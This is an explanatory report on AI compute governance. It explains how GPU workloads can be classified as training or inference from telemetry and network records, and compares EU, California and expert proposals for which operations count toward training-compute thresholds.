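# Metrics for classifying AI training workloads and accounting for compute at low overhead

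## What is measured: the type of workload and the amount of compute

Workload classification means using measurements to decide whether a chip or cluster of chips is running AI training, AI inference or non-AI work. Training fits a model to data, and inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Compute accounting means counting or estimating the operations a workload has used. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations per second.

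Regulators want both measurements because some rules impose duties based on how much computing power goes into a model. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Companies want them because a half-idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one. In either case the chips are doing paid work while they are measured, so it is important to keep overhead, the slowdown that measuring causes, low.

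### Two questions about the same chips

Suppose 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips run for 30 days at 40% of their peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic. They perform 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds, or about 10^25 operations. This total doesn't show the type of workload, because the owner may have used the chips for one large training run, ten runs a tenth of the size, or serving a finished model to customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, use the same three cases to distinguish the amount of compute from the type of workload. They call the total a "compute budget", which the customer divides among workloads as it likes.

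Knowing the type of workload does not reveal the amount of compute either. Eight H100s that fine-tune a small model for the same month and at the same utilisation as the large run use about 8 × 10^21 operations. A perfect classifier labels every chip in both jobs "training", although the large run uses 1,250 times as many operations. A rule about large training runs therefore needs both measurements, with operations assigned to the type of work that used them.

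Total compute has some use even without a classifier, because no single workload can exceed the total. A customer whose total stays below a threshold therefore cannot have run a training job above that threshold on those machines. But the customer may have spread the job over several providers, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of use as well as the quantity.

### What a GPU does

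The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first built to draw images and now run most AI workloads. A modern NVIDIA GPU consists of many identical blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with two kinds of arithmetic unit. CUDA cores do general calculations on individual numbers. Tensor Cores only multiply small tiles of two matrices and add a third, computing D = A × B + C in a single instruction.

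*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that one H100 multiprocessor can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on its Tensor Cores in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 256 on its CUDA cores in 32-bit. Since neural networks consist almost entirely of matrix multiplications, nearly all their operations run on the Tensor Cores, and Pedersen and colleagues treat the remainder as negligible. Measuring Tensor Core activity therefore accounts for almost all the compute. It is less useful for classifying workloads, because training and inference both multiply matrices and can both keep the Tensor Cores busy.

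A chip's speed also depends on memory, since it has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. Multiplying an N × P matrix by a P × M matrix takes 2NPM operations, because each of the N × M results is a sum of P products, and each product requires one multiplication and one addition. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, which began at Google DeepMind, notes that the arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size while the data traffic grows only with the square. Large multiplications therefore keep the Tensor Cores busy. When a calculation uses many numbers only once each, the Tensor Cores sit idle while data arrives, and speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data.

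### One training step and its difference from inference

A model learns in repeated steps, each on a batch of examples. For a language model the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A step has three phases:

1. In the forward pass the batch goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input A by its own matrix of parameters B and hands on the result, C = AB. At the end a formula scores the model's predictions against the actual text, and the score is the loss, L.
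2. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and works out how the loss would change with each parameter. These rates of change are the gradients.
3. In the optimizer update the software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Inference has only the forward pass. There is no loss to reduce, and the parameters stay as they are.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer computes two matrix products instead of one. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input A by its parameter matrix B to produce C, which takes 2NPM operations for N tokens and P × M parameters. The backward pass computes the gradient for the parameters, dL/dB = Aᵀ(dL/dC), and the gradient for the input, dL/dA = (dL/dC)Bᵀ, which the preceding layer needs to compute its own gradients. Each of these products also takes 2NPM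 operations, so the backward pass takes 4NPM. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and inference about 2. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is 60 billion operations per token for training and 20 billion for inference. These estimates leave out attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, whose share of the compute grows with the length of the text.

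The 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is typical but has known exceptions. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the ratio at 1:1 for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to. It rises to 3:1 in later layers when batches are small and the network has no compute-intensive convolutional layers, because every parameter is updated once per batch, however few examples the batch contains.

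*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the extra work of the backward pass as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, because more operations flip more transistors and use more energy. This is true per token, but a meter on the chip measures activity over time. A GPU working near its limit performs roughly the same number of operations per second in training and inference, and processes about three times as many tokens in inference. The factor of three is therefore hard to detect in a busy chip's average power or activity, so a classifier has to look for the pattern of the phases over time.

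According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the optimizer update is the most distinctive part of that pattern. The update reads and rewrites the parameters but does little arithmetic on each, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit it, and the chip's activity drops briefly. Ordinary engineering choices can make this drop rarer or shorter. For example, gradient accumulation sums the gradients from several forward and backward passes before each update, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) updates only a small set of added parameters.

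Training and inference also use memory differently. The backward pass in training needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that storing all of them would take 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. In practice, engineers store a fraction and recompute the rest, which adds to the operations that the chip executes. Inference can discard most intermediate results, but it keeps a cache of earlier tokens' attention data, which takes about 8 gigabytes for an 8,000-token text in a model of the same depth and width.

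Inference also varies over time. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the large matrix multiplications closely resemble those in a training forward pass. The model then generates one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of the attention calculation. A memory-bound period alone is therefore weak evidence of training.

### Who measures whom

How far anyone can rely on a measurement depends on who controls the equipment. Three situations recur in the literature.

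| Situation | Chip | Software | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company measures its own fleet | The company | The company | The company |
| A cloud provider measures a tenant | The provider | The provider runs the host system; the tenant runs its own programs | The provider |
| An outside verifier measures an operator | The operator | The operator | The operator, unless the verifier installs its own or the chip protects its readings |

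Measurements can be wrong even inside a single company, where nobody has much reason to cheat. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large GPU clusters at NVIDIA and found that only about 20% of workloads reported their model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the rate of useful model operations as a share of the chip's peak rate. They could not see the other workloads. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, apparently among the best in the fleet, but the counters on the chips showed 26%, because the training software had counted operations with a formula that did not fit the model's design.

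A cloud provider owns the machines and runs the host operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. The customer controls only the programs it runs on them. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider therefore has billing records that a customer can hardly alter, as well as data on power, network traffic and chip activity that a customer can influence only by changing the workload itself, which would probably slow it down. The provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data. This separation between provider and customer is weaker when the two are the same firm or close partners, as is common among the largest AI developers.

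The outside verifier, such as a national regulator or treaty inspectorate, has the hardest task because the operator controls the full software stack and can rearrange the work at will. Rahman and Tajdari rely on telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself, and acknowledge that in this situation their method needs hardware that stops the operator from altering the readings or feeding in false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp instead give the verifier its own sensor, a current probe clamped around the GPU's power supply cables, which requires physical access to the site. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, makes the most pessimistic assumption, that both the host computer and the GPU may be untrustworthy, and looks for signs of use in timing and memory behaviour that do not depend on the manufacturer's counters.

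### How the problem entered governance research

Heim and colleagues defined workload classification and compute accounting in 2024 with cloud providers in mind. Developers of the largest models often rent their computing power, so providers could act as intermediaries between them and the state, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. From public documents and six interviews with providers, they concluded that providers already collected much of the necessary data as part of billing and maintenance. They rated compute accounting as feasible, and classification as likely feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference. Their scheme distinguished four stages of a model's life (design, training, enhancement such as fine-tuning, and deployment). Later experiments mostly use the coarser classes of training, inference and non-AI.

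Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for classification was thin at the time. Classifiers had distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 workloads. But researchers in this field had mostly run the labelled workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software than a commercial data centre would see. Heim and colleagues added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean a false report to a regulator.

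In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024, revised 2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether anyone can reliably sort workloads into training, inference and non-AI work, for instance from patterns in processor utilisation. They also ask how to reduce the computational overhead of verification enough for large clusters. They list robustness as unsolved, since a customer could add noise or split its work across accounts and providers. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues ask which metrics work best for classification and accounting "while minimizing performance overhead".

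### Scoring the verdicts

Answers to that question are given as percentages, which are easy to misread. A classifier usually assigns one label to a window of readings 5 to 60 seconds long. The table shows hypothetical labels for 1,000 windows, of which 100 were training, 800 inference and 100 non-AI work.

| What the chip was doing | Verdict: training | Verdict: inference | Verdict: non-AI | Total |
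|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Inference | 24 | 768 | 8 | 800 |
| Non-AI | 6 | 14 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 790 | 90 | 1,000 |

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (90 + 768 + 80) / 1,000, or 93.8%.
- Precision for training is the share of "training" verdicts that are right: 90 / 120, or 75%.
- Recall for training is the share of real training windows that the classifier catches: 90 / 100, or 90%.
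- The false-positive rate is the share of non-training windows that it wrongly flags as training: 30 / 900, or 3.3%.
- Macro-F1 combines precision and recall over all the classes. For each class, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.82 for training, 0.97 for inference and 0.84 for non-AI work. The plain average of the three is 0.875.

Macro-F1 is useful because accuracy overstates how well a classifier performs when one class dominates. A program that labeled every one of these windows "inference" would be 80% accurate without detecting any training, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.30.

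Precision depends on how common training is. If only 10 of the 1,000 windows were training, and the recall and false-positive rate stayed as they are in the table, the classifier would catch 9 of them and raise 33 false alarms, and precision would fall from 75% to 21%. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 867 of the 1,404 runs are training, so the precision measured on it would not apply to a data centre that mostly serves customers.

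Compute accounting estimates a quantity rather than a class, so its natural measure is relative error, the gap between the estimate and the true figure divided by the true figure. If the chip counters were right about NVIDIA's 288-GPU job, the job's own report was off by 112%.

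## Which operations count as training compute

The true figure for judging an estimate of training compute depends on which operations count. A meter on a chip can add up every operation the chip executes, but a legal threshold covers only the operations that went into one model. The model's developer will also have used its chips for experiments, tests, data generation and abandoned runs. Two honest accountants with perfect meters can therefore report different totals for the same model if they disagree about which of these operations to include.

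### Legal thresholds

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Companies that put such models on the EU market must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

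The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, while the 10^23 figure is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which is not binding but which the Commission will base its enforcement on. The Commission arrived at 10^23 by looking at eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, still gives 10^23 as the criterion and says the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

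The two EU thresholds also cover different compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a company adds up only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it adds up "cumulative" compute. Under Recital 111 of the Act, a passage that explains the law's intent, this includes compute used for activities meant to make the model more capable before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On this wording, compute used to generate training data counts toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 threshold.

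The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as foundation models (models that can do many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The department must review this definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law applies to developers that have trained such a model or have started to, so developers need to count operations for planned training as well as finished runs. New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rescinded US Executive Order 14110 also used the 10^26 figure.

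### Four sets of counting rules

The Commission's guidelines have an annex on what to include in the 10^25 count. The general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", but the annex lists exceptions, which may change as the technology does.

The other three proposals come from groups with different interests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the position of an association of large AI companies, and recommends leaving out operations that add nothing to the final model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre as outside experts. Lennart Heim, the lead author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, is one of them. They propose two questions for any disputed computation:

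1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the current state of the model?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. To limit paperwork, the proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose the widest count. They would count all the compute a developer uses while developing the final system, with exemptions for freely available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society. Their main concern is gaming, since developers have a reason to move compute into any activity that a rule exempts. One of the three works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

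The table shows whether each item counts toward a model's total under the four proposals.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | No explicit rule | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risk |
| Text generation in reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule | No explicit rule | Yes | Yes |
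| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | No explicit rule | No, if other models could use the data | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No explicit rule | No | Yes, unless it is an existing open model |
| Failed runs and discarded branches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation | No | No explicit rule | No | Yes, unless it only reduces risk |
| Recomputed activations | No | No | No explicit rule | Yes |

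### Fine-tuning and reused models

Fine-tuning is the least disputed item because it changes the parameters of the finished model. California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

For most models, fine-tuning has added little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate, partly by guessing the batch size, that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations to fine-tune its Llama 3 405B model on example answers, or about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 used in pre-training. For a similar model, Tülu 405B from the Allen Institute for AI, they estimate that the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, used only 5 × 10^20 operations. The developers report average test scores of 58.2 without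 this stage and 61.2 with it. Even an accurate count of compute is thus a weak guide to how much a model gains from this kind of training.

LoRA lowers the count further because it skips the gradients for the frozen parameters. Every token still passes forward and backward through the frozen layers, so each frozen parameter takes 4 operations per token instead of 6. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, full fine-tuning takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations and LoRA takes about 2.8 × 10^20.

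It is harder to decide how to treat a company that builds on another's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is more than 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, instead set a separate, fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, provided the work cost more than $10 million.

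Developers can also start a new model from existing parameters or merge several models into one. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the parameters that go into the result. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to train models that others have openly released, because records of how those models were trained are often incomplete and everyone has access to them anyway. To prevent a developer from publishing a partly trained model, downloading it again and excluding its compute, they suggest that regulators still count the compute for any model the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

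When developers merge models, the choice of counting rule can change the total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Summing the operations for all ten gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and that regulators might then have to switch to the sum, but they have seen no evidence of developers doing so yet.

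### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. Generating it takes only forward passes, so it looks like inference in metered data, and the model that generates it may not be the one being trained.

The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data if the data is not publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a company that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell it from human writing.

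Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also use. They compare such data to human-written text, whose production nobody counts, and point out that an auditor can hardly tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They also want to avoid favouring companies that buy their data over companies that generate it themselves. These are good practical reasons, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion fits poorly with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

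Any broad rule is hard to apply to purchased data, because when a developer buys generated text through another company's online service, the operations run on chips that the developer cannot meter. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price paid. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because developers can spend money to avoid using compute. Generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but little money, and a developer can instead pay human writers a lot for data that takes no compute.

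In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", either its text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. The student then needs much less training of its own to reach a given ability. Casper and colleagues regard this as the most important loophole in compute accounting. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which has a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. Its developer produced it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excludes the cost of training R1.

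Leaving out the teacher's training compute creates a loophole. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and then a student with 2 × 10^24. The student's total is about five times the EU threshold for systemic risk if the teacher's training counts, but a fifth of the threshold if it doesn't.

Casper and colleagues were responding to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which they read as including teacher models. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher, but their general rule still covers the forward passes in which the teacher produces private data for the student. Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would count a teacher's forward passes when it guides the student during training, but they see no reliable way to determine how much of the teacher's own training compute to attribute to the student.

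One teacher model can serve dozens of students, and counting its full training compute toward each would push many small models over the threshold. But excluding that compute favours developers who already own a powerful model. The exclusion matters less when the developer also sells the teacher, because a teacher above 10^25 FLOP then falls under the rules itself. It matters most when the developer only uses the teacher internally.

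### Failed runs and evaluation

Developers train many versions of a model that they never release. Some are small experiments, and others are full branches that turn out worse than expected. The Frontier Model Forum would leave these out of the compute count because the final model contains no information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the lessons from such runs to what a developer learns from other people's published research. The European Commission excludes compute that improves the model only through what humans learn from it.

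Casper and colleagues object that this lets developers keep much of their work hidden. They accept that it is often unclear which basic research belongs to which model, and propose that developers explain their choices in an itemised report that regulators can audit.

The exclusion also seems hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule for synthetic data. If a developer trains ten branches and releases the best, it needed all ten to find it, just as it needed all 100 synthetic samples to find the best 10. The guidelines do not discuss this case, so a developer could argue that the other nine branches only taught its staff something and exclude their compute.

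Failed runs are the hardest compute to exclude with a meter, because a branch that the developer will discard next week performs exactly the same operations as one it will keep. Chip readings cannot distinguish the two at the time, so a verifier has to either trust the developer's records or keep its own and wait for the outcome. Crashes create the same problem on a smaller scale. When a chip fails, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and loses the steps since then. According to Erben and colleagues, failures occur about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

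Evaluation means running a finished or partly trained model on test questions. It changes no parameters, so it doesn't count as training under the two questions from Erben and colleagues. The Commission also exempts "purely diagnostic" work such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Counting evaluation would give companies a reason to test less. Casper and colleagues count testing in general but exempt tests that serve only to reduce risks to society, such as tests for national security dangers.

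They extend this exemption to training. A developer that fine-tunes a model to refuse criminal requests could leave that work out of the compute total if it can show that the model did not become more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption for safety training, because the same techniques often improve both safety and capability. The disagreement has little effect on the totals as long as fine-tuning takes about 1% of the compute. It would matter more if companies could label larger stages of training as safety work.

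### Recomputed activations and other arithmetic

Training compute can be counted in hardware operations, which are all those the chip executes, or in model operations, which are only those the algorithm mathematically requires. The two counts differ when a training run recomputes activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because model operations include the computation of each activation only once.

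If the software recomputes all activations, it runs the forward pass twice. Each parameter then takes 8 operations per token instead of 6, so the hardware total is a third higher than the model total. If a chip counter shows 1.2 × 10^25 operations for such a run, the model total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would count it. They prefer to count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero in methods that switch off part of a network, because counting only "necessary" operations lets the developer decide which ones were necessary. Their argument is weaker for recomputation than for distillation, because recomputation adds at most about a third to the compute of ordinary training and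 doing more of it doesn't improve the model. But if recomputation is excluded, a verifier has to know how much the developer did before converting a chip reading into a legal total.

Sources agree more on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum, and Erben and colleagues would all count each operation once, at any precision. Chips can calculate with 32, 16 or 8 bits per number, and each halving roughly doubles the speed, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

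Methods that avoid floating-point arithmetic are harder to classify. The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, while California's also counts integer operations. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with additions, and suggest that the usual 6 operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16. They divide 6 by BitNet's energy savings, a factor of about 38. But an addition that uses little energy is still an operation, so the figure conflicts with their own rule that all operations count equally.

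### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Developers use it to teach language models to solve mathematical problems or write software, among other things. One round has three steps:

1. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, one token at a time.
2. A program or another model, called a reward model, scores the answers.
3. The software runs forward and backward passes on some or all of the answers and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

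Only the third step looks like training in metered data. The first step is inference by every physical measure, even though its only purpose is to improve the model.

Most of the proposals would count the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues count it under their second question because the answers depend on the current state of the model and would be of little use for training a different one. The European Commission does not mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and its rule on private synthetic data also suggests counting it. The Commission does exempt the training of reward models. The Frontier Model Forum's brief has no rule on the subject.

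The effect of counting generation depends on how many tokens the model generates for each token it trains on. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. If the model generates k tokens for each token it trains on, generation therefore makes up 2k / (2k + 6), or k / (k + 3), of the operations in these two steps. That share is 25% if the developer trains once on every generated token, 57% if it keeps one token in four, and 73% if it keeps one in eight.

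Generation can take a much larger share of time than of operations, because a chip that generates one token at a time often waits for data from memory. If a chip reaches 10% of its peak rate during generation and 40% during training, generation takes 57% of its time even with k = 1, although it accounts for only a quarter of the operations.

The most extreme published case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which chose each practice move by searching through possible continuations. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and training on that move took 10^11, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating experience. Language models do not normally search this way, so they likely spend a smaller share of their compute on generating experience.

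Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the language model DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. They do not say how much of this went to generation and how much to parameter updates. If half went to generation, a count that left out everything resembling inference would miss a tenth of the model's training compute. The estimate covers one model from early 2025, and they warn that the balance between pre-training and later stages could shift dramatically. They also note that DeepSeek was the only developer of such reasoning models to have published details of how it divided its compute.

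Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because generating answers counts as training only if someone later uses them to update the parameters. A model that answers 10,000 mathematical problems for an evaluation performs the same operations as one that answers them for reinforcement learning, so a classifier that labels the workload every few seconds lacks the information to distinguish them. If the developer generates answers on one group of chips and updates the parameters on another, the first group never runs a backward pass, and even a perfect classifier will label it "inference" for the whole run. The traffic between the two groups could still give a verifier a clue, since the generating chips need fresh copies of the parameters.

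The usual formula for training compute, 6 operations per parameter per training token, leaves out generation, so the accountant has to add it separately. A count from the hardware includes generation, but it also includes any work the same chips do to serve customers. Erben and colleagues point out that a measurement for the whole GPU cannot show how its operations were divided among processes that ran at the same time. They therefore advise regulators against rules that exclude particular techniques.

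### One model under two rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A developer builds a model with 200 billion parameters. Before pre-training, an earlier model of the same size generates 2.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer keeps the best of it for private use. The table gives operations in units of 10^24, so the EU threshold of 10^25 appears as 10.

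| Work | Calculation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 2.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 2.5 trillion | 1.00 | not included |
| Pre-training on 7 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| Fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 50 billion | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 500 billion tokens | 2 × 200 billion × 500 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 |
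| Reinforcement learning: training on those tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 500 billion | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 10.26 | 9.26 |

The model is above 10^25 under the Commission's rule, so the developer has to notify the Commission, but it is below 10^25 under the rule from Erben and colleagues. The two totals differ by about a tenth, less than the 30% error the Commission accepts in an estimate. At least as the guidelines are worded, the developer could also lower the Commission's total to 9.26 × 10^24, without changing any operations, by making the synthetic data public before training on it.

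Suppose that the developer also spent 1.2 × 10^24 operations on a branch it abandoned and 2.8 × 10^24 on recomputing all activations during pre-training. Casper and colleagues would count both, for a total of 14.26 × 10^24. A meter on all of the developer's chips would show the same figure. Adding a perfect classifier would not turn this reading into the Commission's total. The classifier would remove the 1.2 × 10^24 operations of text generation, which the Commission includes, and keep the 4 × 10^24 from the abandoned branch and the recomputation, which the Commission excludes. The result would be 13.06 × 10^24, about 27% above the Commission's total.

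## Classifying workloads from allocation and network records

Applying any of these counting rules requires knowing which chips were training. A cloud provider can begin to identify them from the records it already keeps for scheduling and billing, which show what each customer rented, for how long, and which machines could exchange data. Reusing these records requires no access to the chips and does not slow the customer's work.

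### What the provider has on file

Providers rent out nodes, computers that usually contain several GPUs. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill some nodes by the second or hour and reserve others for days or months, so the bills show the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, and monitor traffic between nodes to keep the equipment working.

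Rental records alone can be used to rule out most customers as the source of a training run of 10^26 operations. Finishing such a run in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, and a customer with 500 H100s would need 16 years. But a customer that rents 32,500 H100s may be using them for something other than training.

The connections between nodes help rule out more workloads, because nodes that cannot exchange data quickly are of little use in the same training run. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic) and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second.

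Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also ask customers what they intend to run. The provider would collect labelled examples of training and other workloads on each large configuration it offers, and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then compare its classification of the customer's workload with what the customer declared. If the classification was uncertain, staff would investigate. A customer could lie, but the declaration would still give the provider a specific claim to test.

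Each record also fits some ordinary work that isn't training:

| Record | What points to training | Ordinary work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and count | Tens of thousands of AI chips | A large inference service |
| Hours | Constant use for weeks | Inference on a long queue of stored documents; physics simulations |
| Connections | Fast links among all the nodes | Serving a model too large for one node; weather simulations |
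| Traffic between nodes | Large exchanges at regular intervals | Simulations that swap results after every time step |
| Traffic with the outside | Little during the run | Inference on stored documents; simulations |
| Declared purpose | The customer declares training | None, but the customer may hide training under another label |

### What large inference clusters have changed

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out by its use of tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant rate of operations, characteristic communication patterns, and limited contact with outside networks. Inference now uses the same chips and fast connections, which has weakened some of these signs.

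The number of chips has probably lost the most value for classifying workloads. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal by the company Lucid Computing for monitoring inference data centres, uses a rack of 72 GPUs as the unit for serving a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters. A service with 500 such racks has 36,000 GPUs, more than the 90-day training run above. But each rack can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others, whereas in an ordinary training run all the chips have to combine their results. Counting the chips that regularly exchange data is therefore more useful than counting all the chips billed to a customer.

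Fast connections inside a server are also weak evidence that a workload is training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that both training and inference benefit from dividing work among neighbouring chips, so bandwidth within servers may not distinguish them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the same work treats high bandwidth among clusters of chips as a distinctive need of large-scale training. The two claims are compatible because the second concerns links between much larger groups of chips.

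A single bandwidth threshold is nonetheless hard to set. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) modelled how training and inference respond to faster or slower networks, at scales of up to 4,096 GPUs. The point at which performance drops sharply varied substantially between workloads. A threshold that suits one training job may therefore miss another or misclassify an inference service as training.

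Low external traffic is no longer a dependable sign of training either. O'Gara and colleagues report that developers are strongly interested in training one model across several distant clusters, which requires traffic between sites. A constant rate of operations is still typical of training, but inference on stored documents can be equally steady. Communication patterns are the most reliable of these signs, at least for training that synchronises after every step.

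### Traffic in training and in serving

Data parallelism produces the most recognisable traffic pattern. Several copies of a model train on different examples, and after each step they must add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. They usually do this with an operation called AllReduce, which gives every copy the sum of all the gradients. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes the resulting traffic as gradient exchanges the size of the model.

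For a model with 200 billion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient, each exchange involves 400 gigabytes of gradients. In a common version of AllReduce, each copy of the model sends nearly twice that amount, once to compute the sums and once to distribute them. If a copy occupies 128 chips, each chip sends about 6 gigabytes per step. A network counter would show a similar amount leaving every chip at every step for weeks.

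When an operator serves the same model, each copy loads its parameters once and then answers requests. The chips running a copy may exchange a lot of data with one another, but they have little need to communicate with chips running other copies because there are no gradients to share. A map of the traffic therefore shows separate groups of chips for serving and one connected group for training.

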